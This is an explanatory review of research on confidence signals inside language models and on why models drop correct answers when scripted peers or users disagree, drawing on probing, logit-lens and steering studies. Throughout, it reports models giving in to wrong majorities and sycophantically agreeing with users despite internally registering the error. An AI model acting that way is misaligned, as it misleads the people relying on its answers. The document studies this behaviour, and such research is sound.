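# Confidence inside language models and what peer disagreement does to it

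## What confidence inside a model means and how peer disagreement is tested

A large language model takes in text and computes how likely each possible continuation is. Developers increasingly run several models together, with one reading the others' answers before it gives its own. They hope the models will correct each other's mistakes, but seeing other answers can also make a model give up a right one. Researchers now measure how often that happens and look inside the models to see what changes when it does.

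*One Axis, No Brake*, a July 2026 paper by Hu, examines whether a system could screen out bad changes of answer. Hu asked Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, why an ice cube melts in a hand, and it correctly answered that heat moves from the hand to the ice cube. Hu then showed it that three peers had all picked the reverse, and the model switched to their answer. The peers gave no reasons, since Hu's set-up shows the model only how many peers chose each option, sometimes with their average confidence.

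A change like this, from a correct first answer to a wrong second answer after disagreement, is a flip. Several papers call it a harmful revision, and call the opposite change, from wrong to correct, a beneficial revision. The flip alone does not show whether Qwen2.5-7B was sure of its first answer, in any sense that applies to a network. It also does not show whether the model's internal state still carried the information that heat flows from warm to cold when it gave the second answer. Answering either question requires a definition of confidence and some way of reading a network.

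### Inside the network

A model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and keeps a long list of numbers, a vector, for each token. The vectors pass through a stack of layers (Llama-3.1-8B, which turns up in many of these experiments, has 32). Each layer contains attention heads, which copy information from other tokens to the current one, and a second component, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, which transforms the vector where it stands. The layer then adds both results to the vector it received. In the notation of Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026), in *Not Just RLHF*, slightly simplified:

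new x = x + Attention(x) + MLP(x)

The running vector x is called the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds to it, so a researcher can inspect or overwrite it at any layer. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

A network's activations are the numbers it computes between its input and its output. Reading them requires the model's parameters, so nearly all the internal evidence comes from open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters. Outside researchers can usually test the strongest closed models only through their answers.

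### Three things that go by the name of confidence

Answer probability is the probability that the model's output assigns to an answer option. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, measure it at the point where the model is about to give its answer letter. They take the next-token probabilities, keep only those for the option letters and rescale them to sum to 1. Suppose A, B, C and D get 0.36, 0.12, 0.06 and 0.06, and other tokens get the remaining 0.40. Dividing each option's probability by their total of 0.60 gives 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, so the model's answer is A, with confidence 0.6.

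Reported confidence is what a model states when asked how confident it is. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) had models rate their confidence from 1 ("essentially guessing") to 10 ("virtually certain"). A model generates the rating "8" the same way it generates the answer "B", so the paper treats the rating as auxiliary self-report, not as a calibrated probability.

The third measure of confidence is a signal that a researcher computes from the model's activations before the model answers. This signal may track correctness well even where the model's stated confidence does not, and nothing in the architecture forces the three measures to agree.

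To compare them, researchers ask how well each one separates a model's correct answers from its wrong ones. That separation is what "self-knowledge" means in this literature, and the word implies nothing about awareness. The usual grade is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is easier to compute by hand than its name suggests. Take four questions. The model got two right, with confidence 0.9 and 0.6, and two wrong, with confidence 0.7 and 0.3. Now pair each correct answer with each wrong one:

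- 0.9 against 0.7: the correct answer scores higher
- 0.9 against 0.3: the correct answer scores higher
- 0.6 against 0.7: the wrong answer scores higher
- 0.6 against 0.3: the correct answer scores higher

Three of the four pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order, so a model with confidence 0.99 on every correct answer and 0.98 on every wrong one would score 1 while being badly overconfident.

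### Tools for reading and changing activations

Kumarappan and Mujoo explain their instruments with one question about what Kant held to be good without qualification. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct picks D, "a good will", when the prompt contains only the question, but picks A, "right action", when the prompt also includes other models' responses asserting A.

A linear probe is a classifier that predicts the correct letter from a weighted sum of the entries in a residual-stream vector. The researcher fits the probe to vectors from one layer, collected over many questions in runs without disagreement, then freezes it and applies it to runs with disagreement. With four options, accuracy near 25% would mean that disagreement has erased the signal, while accuracy well below 25% would mean that the probe systematically predicts a wrong letter. On the Kant question, the frozen probe at the last layer predicts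 A with 81% confidence.

The logit lens decodes the vector from an intermediate layer into words as if the last layer had produced it. For the Kant question, A first overtakes D at layer 17. The lens can miss information because intermediate layers may not store it in the format that the output uses. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) uses a refinement, the Jacobian lens, which first maps a layer to the output using that layer's average effect on the last layer.

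Probes and lenses only read activations, while activation patching changes them. The researcher copies one layer's vector from the run without disagreement into the run with it, then lets the remaining layers compute as usual. If patching at layer 16 restores D, the harmful change was already in the residual stream by that layer. Steering also changes the computation, by adding or removing a direction in the activations. For instance, Hu took the difference between average activations on correctly and wrongly answered questions, and added multiples of it to test whether the model would keep its answers more or less often.

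### The two-round test

In the standard experiment, a model answers a question alone, sees the answers of several peers, and then answers again. The peers are almost always scripted. Qu and colleagues used six, with names drawn from a pool and lines such as "I am leaning toward (D)". The original question and the model's first answer stayed in the conversation. Sometimes all six peers gave the same wrong answer, sometimes they all gave the correct one, and sometimes they split.

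The flip rate is a share of the questions the model got right in the first round, because only those can produce a flip. The rate of beneficial revisions is a share of the questions it first got wrong. In *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, Weng, Chen and Wang (2025) ran an early version of the test that also covered closed models such as GPT-4o. They counted conformity in the same way, but took the model's first answer from a separate run without peers.

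Hussain and Nielbo (2026) tested 23 open-weight models in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*. When a group unanimously gave a wrong answer, the models abandoned 22.8% of their correct answers on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and 71.0% on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall.

Lucky guesses complicate such numbers. A model that guesses on a multiple-choice question will sometimes be right, and if it then switches, it has only given up a guess. Hussain and Nielbo estimate that guesses make up roughly 12% of correct answers at the average MMLU score, and up to 57% on GPQA, a much harder science exam. To limit this problem, Kumarappan and Mujoo keep only questions on which the model gives the correct option a probability above 0.8 when nobody disagrees.

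The other is restlessness, the tendency of models to change some answers when asked twice. Hu and Qu told six open-weight models to double-check and answer again, with no peers and no suggested answer, and 10.3% of correct answers turned wrong. Six lines of neutral reminders raised that to 19.7%. *Geometric Parrots* (2026), a peer test on ten models that take images as well as text, therefore subtracts each model's own re-ask rate from its rate under peers. Otherwise, part of a model's ordinary instability would be counted as peer influence, more so for some models than for others.

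The scripts also differ in whether they include an argument. Hu's tally has none, while in *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models* (Laustsen, 2026) the peer is another real model that disagrees and explains why, and the outcome measured is the shift in the probability of the receiver's decision. A flip rate alone does not distinguish persuasion by a reason from pressure from a headcount. Yibo Hu is an author of three of the papers above, which share several of the same small models and many of the same questions, so their agreement is somewhat weaker evidence than three independent results would be.

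### Asch, and the difference between compliance and acceptance

The design goes back to experiments by the psychologist Solomon Asch, described in *Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955). He seated one real subject among six to eight students who were secretly working for him. Everyone said aloud which of three lines matched a standard line, and on 12 of 18 trials the students working for Asch all gave the same wrong answer. People matching the lines under ordinary conditions err less than 1% of the time, but Asch's 123 subjects went along with the majority in 36.8% of these judgements. About a quarter of them never did. Subjects erred 3.6% of the time against one opponent, 13.6% against two and 31.8% against three, and larger majorities added little. Subjects with one truthful partner made a quarter as many errors.

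The effect has held up in replications. Franzen and Mader (2023) repeated the experiment in Bern and found an error rate of 33%, reported in *The power of social influence*. They also cite a meta-analysis of 44 close replications with an average error rate of 25%.

When Asch interviewed his subjects afterwards, those who had yielded gave different reasons. Some had quickly concluded "I am wrong, they are right," while others had yielded so as "not to spoil your results", but the experiment scored both the same way.

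Also in 1955, Deutsch and Gerard, in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, named two influences behind such answers. Informational influence leads a person to take what others say as evidence about reality. Normative influence leads a person to conform to what others expect, and they noted that someone who does this can "say things which one disbelieves". To weaken normative influence, they put subjects behind partitions and had them press buttons instead of speaking. Average errors fell modestly, from 7.08 to 5.92 out of 24, though the true effect may be larger because many subjects had not grasped that their answers were anonymous. Commitment had a much larger effect, with errors falling to 2.52 or fewer when subjects wrote down their own judgement before learning the others'. Language-model tests differ on this point, since only some leave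 the first answer in the conversation.

Kelman (1958), in *Compliance, identification, and internalization*, tested the distinction by examining when people express a changed opinion. As Kelman (2006) recounts in *Interests, Relationships, Identities*, Black college freshmen heard a recorded interview about an aspect of the Supreme Court's 1954 ruling on school segregation. For some the speaker had power over rewards and punishments, for others he was attractive, and for others he was credible. Students who had heard the powerful speaker expressed the new opinion only on a questionnaire that he would see, which Kelman calls compliance. Those who had heard the credible speaker expressed it whether or not he was watching or they were thinking about him, which Kelman calls internalization. Those who had heard the attractive speaker expressed it when their relationship to him was salient, an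 intermediate case that Kelman calls identification.

Later work mostly uses a simpler pair of terms, compliance and acceptance. *Quantifying compliance and acceptance through public and private social conformity* (Sowden, Koletsi and colleagues, 2018) defines compliance as agreeing in public without changing one's own belief, and acceptance as changing the belief too. It cites an Asch-type experiment in which conformity fell from 43% in public to 12.5% in private, compared with 1% for people under no pressure. Most of the effect was therefore compliance, but some conformity remained when nobody could see the answer.

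The distinction is harder to apply to a language model, because it is unclear what a model would gain by agreeing with fictitious peers. Hu and Qu use the word "conformity" only to describe how answers change, and make no claim about human-like cognition. Still, the interviews raised a question that also applies to models, which is whether the internal state changes when the model gives a wrong second answer. Researchers can vary whether the peers see the answer, as the psychologists did. Unlike Asch, who could not observe his students' internal states, they can also examine the model's activations.

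### Peers and users

In ordinary use, the disagreement comes from the user, and researchers call it sycophancy when the model gives in. Asch's subjects answered after hearing what Asch elsewhere called "a group of equals". Scripted peers have a similar standing, but a user does not. Developers tune chat models partly on human ratings, which can reward agreement with the user.

Pressure from peers and pressure from users can reach a model in the same format. Chat models receive text in labelled roles, such as user, assistant (the model's own earlier output) and, in some models, tool. In their main condition, Kumarappan and Mujoo put the peers' answers in a user message. Three named peers flipped 75.75% of answers, while a user who flatly asserted the same wrong answer flipped 44.0%. Padding the user's message to the length of the peers' raised the user figure only to 45.5%. But the peers also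 gave arguments and said that they agreed with each other, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of hearing from peers rather than a user.

Models also do not always give way to a user. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) classified 32,340 responses from 14 models to users who challenged them. The models validated the user in 85% of responses and kept their original claim in 65%, so a conciliatory tone does not reliably show whether a model has changed its answer.

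This matters because many studies that look inside models involve a user and no peers. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026), a user challenges a correct answer, and the probes read individual attention heads. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) studies agreement with a user's suggestion in models that write out their reasoning. These results may not transfer to peers. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compares a user who names a wrong answer with one who only asks "Are you sure?" The two sets of ten attention heads behind the model's responses have only four in common. If two kinds of objection from a user work through largely different parts of a network, there is little reason to assume that objections from peers work through the same parts as either. Fewer internal studies use actual peers, but those that do, such as *Not Just RLHF*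 and *Silent Dissent* (2026), bear more directly on the ice-cube case.

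## Three accounts of why a model drops a correct answer

Three accounts could explain why Qwen2.5-7B switched to its peers' answer on the ice-cube question. On the override account, the model still encoded that heat moves from the hand to the ice but gave a different answer. On the replacement account, the peers' votes changed what the model encoded about the question. On the cue-following account, the model mainly copied an answer that appeared in its prompt, and it mattered little that the answer came from peers.

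The three accounts differ about the state that the network computes from a prompt containing the disagreement. None of them involves forgetting, because a conversation does not alter a model's parameters. The same model can answer correctly again when asked in a fresh conversation.

### Override: the error registers and the model agrees anyway

This account is older than the research on peers. *Overthinking the Truth* (Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt, 2023) tested GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and ten other models on prompts that contained no disagreement. Each prompt held up to 40 worked examples of a classification task. In the harmful condition, every label was wrong in the same way, so tomato, garlic and kale might all be labeled "sport". The model then had to label a new item, such as beet.

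The logit lens gives a label after each layer. In the early layers, accuracy was much the same whether the examples were correct or false. In GPT-J, the two accuracies diverged between layers 13 and 14, and false examples lowered accuracy from there on. Skipping every layer after the 16th raised GPT-J's average accuracy under false examples from 37.4% to 47.7%. Much of the drop came from a few late attention heads that attend to the labels of similar earlier items and make those labels more likely. Removing five of them, about 1% of GPT-J's heads, closed 38.9% of the accuracy gap between correct and false examples on average, while removing five random heads barely helped.

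Halawi and colleagues had conjectured that in such cases the model "knows" the right answer but "says" the wrong one, but their results support a weaker version. With correct examples, GPT-J's first 16 layers reached 64.0% accuracy, so false examples had already lowered accuracy by 16 points at that depth. The copying heads also fit the cue-following account at least as well, since they carry a label over from the context.

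*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) is the most outspoken current defence of this account, and it cites Halawi and colleagues as forerunners. Pandey imagines a user who believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia. Under "blind agreement", the model has learned to please and does not distinguish correct beliefs from incorrect ones. Under "registered-but-overridden", the model detects the error with the same machinery it uses for any false statement, but later components produce agreement anyway. Pandey claims that the second explanation holds for twelve open-weight models, citing as evidence that the same few attention heads signal a false statement whether it stands alone or comes from a user. If that is right, developers do not need to teach the model to detect the error, and a monitor could in principle read the existing signal. Pandey's tests involve a single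 user and no peers.

A model could register that Sydney is the wrong answer for Australia's capital without representing the correct one, Canberra. The word "override" tends to cover both this case and the case where the model has the correct answer available. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou make a more careful claim about how models respond to peers. They look for an unstated premise inside the model, rather than the answer or an error signal. For example, to name the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands, a model must first identify the country as Spain. They report that models which give in to the majority often still represent "Spain". They call such a model a silent dissenter, and specify that "dissent" refers to a represented premise, "not a belief".

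*Sycophantic Anchors* adds the hypothesis that if a model must suppress its knowledge of the correct answer to give in, then greater initial confidence means there is more to suppress, which should leave a stronger trace in the model's activations.

### Replacement: the right answer loses its place

Kumarappan and Mujoo also describe suppression, but they draw the opposite conclusion, that the model does not keep its original answer intact while giving a different one. In their view, disagreement suppresses the features that were active when the model answered alone, and does not activate any dedicated mechanism for agreeing with others. Features here are patterns in the activations that appear on a recognisable kind of input, such as humanities questions or claims of unanimous agreement.

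They distinguish suppression from what they call substitution, where a frozen probe points to a wrong letter. Only substitution is full replacement. Suppression alone could leave the right answer weakened but still readable, which is compatible with the override account.

*When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) put a user's wrong opinion ("I believe the right answer is B") before exam questions, and seven models of roughly 7 billion parameters agreed with it 63.7% of the time on average. The researchers then used the logit lens to score the options at each layer of Llama-3.1-8B, from 0 for the least favoured to 1 for the most favoured. The correct option pulled ahead from around layer 16 when the prompt contained no opinion, but with the wrong opinion the model "never establishes a strong preference for the correct answer". Despite its title, the paper therefore describes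 something closer to replacement, because there was no strong preference to override. Pandey nevertheless counts it as a case of late override. The experiment also only partly resembles a flip, because the opinion came before the question and the model had given no first answer to abandon.

Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Believed but Not Said*, had ten agents discuss a factual question while some of them pushed a false answer. After each round, they asked the other agents for their own answers in a separate call that no other agent saw. These agents gave the false answer more often in private than they endorsed it in public, whereas agents merely going along with the group should endorse it more often in public. Huang and colleagues conclude that private answers change, and they use the term "belief collapse", but by private belief they mean only the answer an agent gives from its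 current context. Their result is evidence for replacement, but they did not examine activations, so it does not show what, if anything, was replaced inside the network.

Such a change is at least possible. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that information a model represents as factual at the start of a conversation can be represented as non-factual by the end, while generic information mostly keeps its status. This supports the replacement account but undermines one of the main tools for testing it, the frozen probe, which is reliable only if the direction it learned keeps its meaning. If the meaning shifts during the conversation, the probe may indicate a wrong answer when the model has only started to encode the right one differently.

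### Cue-following: an answer in the prompt is enough

The usual peer test introduces both a speaker and an answer. Hu and Qu kept the sentence "The answer is B", deleted the speaker, and found that most correct answers still flipped. They mainly argue that a benchmark must report how many answers flip with no speaker before anyone can say how much of the remaining effect is social. Their working hypothesis is that models treat each repetition of an assertion as new evidence. If so, most of the effect would be what Deutsch and Gerard call informational influence, and little would come from pressure to fit in.

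A formal theory along these lines comes from Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*. Let q(y) be the probability a model gives to answer y before any outside answer arrives, and p(y) its probability afterwards. In slightly simplified notation, their law is

p(y) ∝ q(y)^w × exp(φ(y))

The exponent w is the weight on the model's earlier view. The term φ boosts the proposed answer and is zero for all others. A reasoner who follows Bayes' rule has w = 1, but Kawada and Kellis measured weights between 0.20 and 0.65 on arithmetic problems.

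Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 0.8 and a wrong one 0.1, a lead of 8 to 1. With w = 0.4, the lead shrinks to 8^0.4, or about 2.3 to 1, before the wrong option gets any boost. A boost that multiplies the wrong option's odds by 3 then flips the answer, whereas a Bayesian reasoner would still favor the right option by more than 2 to 1. On this theory, initial confidence protects an answer, but much less than it would for a Bayesian reasoner, and the most persuasive wrong answers are those the model already found plausible.

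The formula represents the influence of peers, users, retrieved documents and calculators through w and φ, with no separate term for social pressure. The values of w and φ can depend on the source. The models kept more of their earlier view when a user supplied a number than when a tool did.

Kawada and Kellis also looked inside the models, and their result conflicts with Kumarappan and Mujoo's. They found that the promotion of the proposed answer was nine times larger than the suppression of the true one. The two papers used different tasks and measured suppression differently, so both results may be correct, but they cannot both describe flips in general.

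Kawada and Kellis found that, on logic problems, models adopted 93–100% of the proposed answers that they had correctly rejected when asked only to check them. Pandey would interpret this as override, in which the model detects an error but goes along with it. In Kawada and Kellis's interpretation, the model can run the check, but the result has little or no influence on which answer it uses, so a tendency to agree doesn't have to override it. In Llama, they could decode a signal for the verdict, but steering along it left the answer effectively unchanged.

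The main objection to cue-following is that the audience seems to matter. If models were only following cues, the same wrong answer should sway them equally whoever will see the reply, and *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) describes tests in which it did not. Conformity rose when the ballot was named instead of secret, or when the vote would count in a performance review, and five of the six models showed this kind of effect. *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) compares the direction in which Llama-3.1-70B's residual stream changes at each layer when the answer becomes public with the direction in which it changes under informational influence. Clearly different directions would suggest that social pressure is a separate cause.

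The cue-following account excludes anything only if the cue is the proposed answer itself. A defender can correctly reply that "your ballot is public" is also a cue in the prompt, but everything that influences a language model in conversation arrives as input, so an account that counts any input as a cue excludes nothing.

### Why more than one account can be right

Cue-following describes what in the prompt triggers the switch, while override and replacement describe what then happens to the correct answer. When a model copies an answer from the prompt, it may still retain the correct one (override) or lose it (replacement). Hu and Qu's result is therefore compatible with either account, and refutes only the idea that a model must have someone to defer to before it switches answers.

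Override and replacement contradict each other only when they are about the same model, layer and piece of information. In the ice cube example, Qwen2.5-7B could lose all trace of the correct option's letter and still encode that heat flows from warm to cold. A probe for the letter would then support replacement, while a search for the premise would support override.

The depth at which each answer appears also matters. In GPT-J, the middle layers still favoured the right label before late heads copied the false one. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* found a different order when a user names a wrong answer. The user's opinion affected the outcome from around layer 12, through one set of heads, while the model retrieved its own answer only from layer 17 onwards, through another set. In that case, there may be no finished correct answer for the user's opinion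 to override.

Results also differ between models. Steering the verdict signal had no effect when Kawada and Kellis tried it in Llama, but it did shift the answer in Gemma, another family of open models. A general theory of flips would have to explain this difference, which the accounts so far mostly just describe.

### Where the predictions differ

Proponents of these accounts state only some of the predictions below outright, and the others follow from the mechanisms they propose. Asking the model privately is a weaker test than it appears if the peers' messages are still in the prompt, because the model can still follow them as a cue. A wrong private answer is then evidence against override for the sake of an audience, but it can't distinguish replacement from cue-following.

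| Observation | Override | Replacement | Cue-following |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial confidence as protection | Limited protection, since a model can be sure and still give in; the surer it was, the stronger the trace of conflict | Some protection, since there is more support to suppress before the answer changes | Partial protection, since the earlier lead counts at a discount; plausible wrong answers persuade most |
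| Removal of the speaker | Far fewer flips, if the model is deferring to someone | No firm prediction | Most flips remain while the proposed answer stays in the prompt |
| Probes after the flip | The right answer, a premise of it or an error signal is still readable | A frozen probe falls to chance, or points to the wrong answer | The proposed answer gains strongly; the right one may remain readable |
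| Private answers | The right answer returns, if the model agreed for the sake of an audience | The wrong answer persists | The wrong answer persists while the peers' text is in the prompt |
| Steering | Strengthening the retained premise or error signal brings back the right answer | Restoring the suppressed features helps; damping an "agreement" direction does little | Blocking the heads that carry over the proposed answer helps; strengthening an error signal does little |

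## Whether models carry a confidence signal of their own

The override, replacement and cue-following accounts all make predictions about a model's initial confidence, so they assume it has some before any peer responds. When Qwen2.5-7B first answered that heat moves from the hand to the ice cube, it assigned that option a probability. It is less clear that the network also tracked how likely its answer was to be right.

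People who say that a model "tracks its own confidence" can mean several things. The weakest claim is that a researcher can predict from the activations whether the answer will be correct. A stronger claim is that the activations carry information about correctness that the output probability and the reported confidence lack. The strongest is that the model uses this information, so that changing it changes what the model does. Evidence for the weakest claim proves little about the others, because a probe may be picking up from the wording how hard the question is.

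### Predicting correctness before the answer

This research goes back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, in which Kadavath and colleagues (2022) asked models whether their own answers were true and trained a probe to predict from a question whether the model would answer it correctly. Their models were proprietary and they released no code, so later researchers rebuilt the test on open models.

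Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, did so with six open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. They recorded the residual stream at the last token of each question, before the model had generated anything, then let the model answer and marked the result. Their probe is about as simple as a probe can be:

w = (mean activation before correct answers) − (mean activation before wrong answers)

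A new question's score is the position of its activation along the direction w. The researchers learned w from trivia questions only and applied it to other subjects. They compared the score with the confidence, from 0 to 100%, that the model reported when asked, and with a classifier given only the text of the question, encoded by a separate model. The classifier could learn which kinds of question a given model gets wrong, but it had no access to that model's activations. The table gives the range of AUROC across the six models.

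| Questions | Probe on activations | Classifier on question text | Reported confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia (used for training) | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Countries of cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 | 0.50–0.76 |
| Simple sums | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 | 0.50–0.91 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 | 0.50–0.67 |
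| School word problems (GSM8K) | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 |

On trivia, the text classifier beat the probe for five of the six models, so a good probe score on trivia is no evidence of an inner signal. The probe did better than the classifier on questions about birth years or cities, because the direction in the activations still worked there, while the classifier's knowledge of trivia topics helped less.

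The probe stopped working on school word problems. More training data did not help, and the score for the largest model was only 0.50, no better than guessing. Yet the probe could handle sums such as 5 plus 2, and a probe trained on the word problems themselves did reasonably well. The activations therefore contain something that predicts success at mathematical reasoning, but it lies along a different direction from the one for facts, so the network does not have a single signal of likely correctness that works for every subject.

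On factual questions, the direction behaves somewhat like confidence. Some models replied "I don't know" even though the prompt required an answer, and those questions had the lowest scores. Mistral 7B's high-scoring questions included the birth years of Darwin and Einstein, which it answered correctly. One of its highest-scoring mistakes was a near miss, giving A. A. Milne's birth year as 1892 instead of 1882.

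The signal also carries over to other languages, which makes it harder to explain by wording alone. In *Shared Doubt*, Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026) trained a probe on Qwen3-8B's activations at the end of its answers to French questions. The probe scored 0.82 on both new French questions and Spanish ones, but only 0.70 on English ones.

### How much of the signal is the model's own

A model's activations on a question reflect features of the question that any model could detect, such as an obscure subject. They may also reflect what happened inside that particular model, such as whether it retrieved the fact. Only this second kind of information would give the model privileged knowledge of its own correctness, meaning knowledge that an outside observer could not get.

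In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues (2026) tested for such knowledge by comparing two kinds of probe trained to predict whether Qwen2.5-7B would answer a question correctly. One used Qwen's own activations, and the other used the activations of Llama-3.1-8B or Gemma-2-9B when given the same question.

Across the full test sets, probes that read the model itself did not reliably outperform outside probes. The outside probes did as well for two of the three models on factual questions and for all three on mathematics. By itself, this would suggest that the probes mostly measure how hard a question is.

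But any two of the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. A probe that predicts Gemma's failures from Gemma's activations will therefore usually be right about Qwen too, even if Qwen has a private signal. Ashuach and colleagues removed this overlap by testing the same probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On these questions, a model's own activations predicted its correctness better than the other model's did, for all three models on all three factual datasets. A model's own activations still had no advantage on mathematics.

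The factual advantage is real but small, closing about 5% of the gap between the outside probe's score and a perfect one. When the researchers added a 32-billion-parameter model as another outside observer, the advantage was at most 0.034 AUROC averaged over layers and 0.081 at the best layer. It was absent in the earliest layers and appeared from about layer 10 to 15, which fits the idea that it comes from retrieving facts from memory.

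Questions that split two models are the ones on which real peers could mislead or correct each other. On factual questions, then, a model has a little information of its own to weigh against its peers' answers, but these probes detected none on mathematics. Because the probes read only the question, they do not test whether a model's activations become more informative after it answers.

### What activations add to the output

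Errors that a model makes with full confidence are the hardest test for any internal signal. Ashuach and colleagues cite Chi and colleagues (2025), who found that a model's internal state looks the same when it retrieves a wrong fact as when it retrieves a right one. If that were true in general, no probe could detect such errors.

Wang (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, searched for such errors in questions about company filings. Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each read an excerpt and worked out a figure step by step. Wang then had the models answer each question eight more times, with some randomness, and counted the original answer as confident if all eight repeats matched it. On FinQA, a set of questions written by financial analysts, 15–23% of the confident answers were wrong.

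Among these confident answers, the model's output identified errors poorly. The best single output signal, either token probabilities or the model's true-or-false verdict on its own answer, reached an AUROC of only 0.55 to 0.62. A linear probe on the activations reached 0.70 to 0.77, and a probe that read only the end of the prompt, before the model began its answer, reached 0.70 to 0.73.

Wang's controls reduce this effect but do not remove it. The same kind of probe scored 0.625 when Wang trained it on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing and can only pass on surface features of the text. The fair baseline is therefore nearer 0.63 than 0.5, which leaves a gain of roughly 0.08 to 0.14. The estimate is rough because Wang tested the random network on all answers, not just confident ones. Probes trained on FinQA also lost 0.07 to 0.16 AUROC when tested on another set of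 financial questions, and probes trained on that set lost a similar amount on FinQA. Probes tested on a different dataset from the one they were trained on usually did worse than the output signals.

The probe did particularly well on calculation errors. This is compatible with the finding that models have no privileged knowledge in mathematics, because the two papers make different comparisons. Wang compared a model's activations with its own output, while Ashuach and colleagues compared one model's activations with another's. A model's activations can contain information about an error that its output lacks, and the activations of a second model reading the same question may contain that information too.

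### Checking an answer after giving it

There is a theoretical reason to expect more information about whether an answer is right after the model writes it than before. A model that always writes its most probable answer may give that answer a low probability, but it can't give a different answer a higher one. Psychologists call a system first-order if this probability is its only measure of confidence. A second-order system evaluates its choice separately, and that evaluation can favor a different answer.

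*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, April 2026) looks for a second-order signal. It builds on *How do LLMs compute verbal confidence?*, an earlier paper by an overlapping team, which found that models store an evaluation at the line break right after an answer and use it later if asked how confident they are.

The researchers' main model, Gemma 3 27B, answered 7,227 trivia questions and reported its confidence in each answer. In a new prompt, they showed the model its answer, asked whether it was correct, and then asked for a second attempt. They probed the activations at the line break after the answer. Activations in these models depend only on the text up to that point, so they could not reflect the request to check the answer, which came later.

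When Gemma checked its own answers, it accepted 98% of the correct ones but also 68% of the wrong ones. The probability it had given to an answer predicted which wrong answers it would reject no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.48. Reported confidence reached 0.74, and the probe reached 0.96. The probe's score measures how well it predicts Gemma's verdict, which is often mistaken, and not how well it detects errors. But it indicates that the network has largely determined its verdict before anyone asks for one.

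Predicting which errors the model can *fix* is harder. Gemma changed 856 of its wrong answers, and about a third of the new answers were right. Neither its reported confidence nor any combination of output signals predicted which new answers were right. The probe scored only 0.61, though in Qwen 2.5 7B it reached 0.77, compared with 0.57 for the output signals. When the researchers gave Gemma a planted wrong answer to check instead of its own, the probe's score rose to between 0.81 and 0.86. This setup is closer to hearing a wrong answer from a peer, although no peer argues for the answer.

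The researchers also replaced the token embeddings of the answer in the prompt with averages, which almost destroyed Gemma's ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Its sensitivity fell from 1.17 to 0.09, where 0 means no discrimination. Restoring only the original activation at the line break, at layer 30, recovered about 74% of the loss, so that activation is sufficient for much of the ability. It isn't necessary, though. Deleting it alone changed nothing, apparently because the last token of the answer carries much the same information. Deleting both activations did more damage than deleting only the answer token's.

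Probes could also predict Gemma's verdict from tokens later in the prompt, but restoring the activations there did not change its answer. This matters for every probing result in this literature, because a probe can succeed at a position that has no effect on the model's behaviour.

Probes can also find correct answers that a model does not give. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) trained one probe to predict the correct option and another to predict the option the model would choose. In two model families, the probe for the correct option was consistently more accurate than the model, even without any disagreement from peers or users. So if researchers find the correct answer inside a model that has just changed its answer after disagreement, they need to show that the gap between the probe's accuracy and the model's is larger than it was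 before the disagreement.

### What reported confidence responds to

Gemma's reported confidence separated right from wrong trivia answers about as well as its token probabilities did, with AUROCs of 0.74 and 0.76. Reported confidence often does far worse in smaller models, as the table above shows. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) investigated why in *Wired for Overconfidence*, using Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B.

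Each model answered a factual question and then rated its confidence from 0 to 99. Whenever the answer was wrong, the researchers reran the rating as though the model had given the correct answer. They measured how much this shifted the model's preference between high ratings (70 and above) and low ones (30 and below). To find the parts of the network that inflate confidence in errors, they limited their main analysis to cases where the *correct* answer made confidence drop sharply.

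They traced the inflation to a small set of MLPs and attention heads, mostly in the middle and late layers. Removing this circuit's 3,000 most important connections, out of more than half a million, cut the preference for high ratings by 74–79%.

A control experiment tested what the circuit responds to. Asked for Henry Feilden's occupation, Qwen had answered "architect". The correct answer is "politician", and the researchers replaced Qwen's answer in four ways. Averaged over many such questions, the preference for high ratings changed as follows:

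- the correct answer ("politician"): −8.50
- another wording of it ("political leader"): −8.24
- a plausible wrong answer ("priest"): −7.71
- an unrelated phrase ("board game"): −8.68

Replacing Qwen's answer with one it had not given lowered its confidence by about the same amount whether the new answer was true, false or absurd. Zhao and colleagues say the model is confident in an answer because it gave that answer, not because the answer is true.

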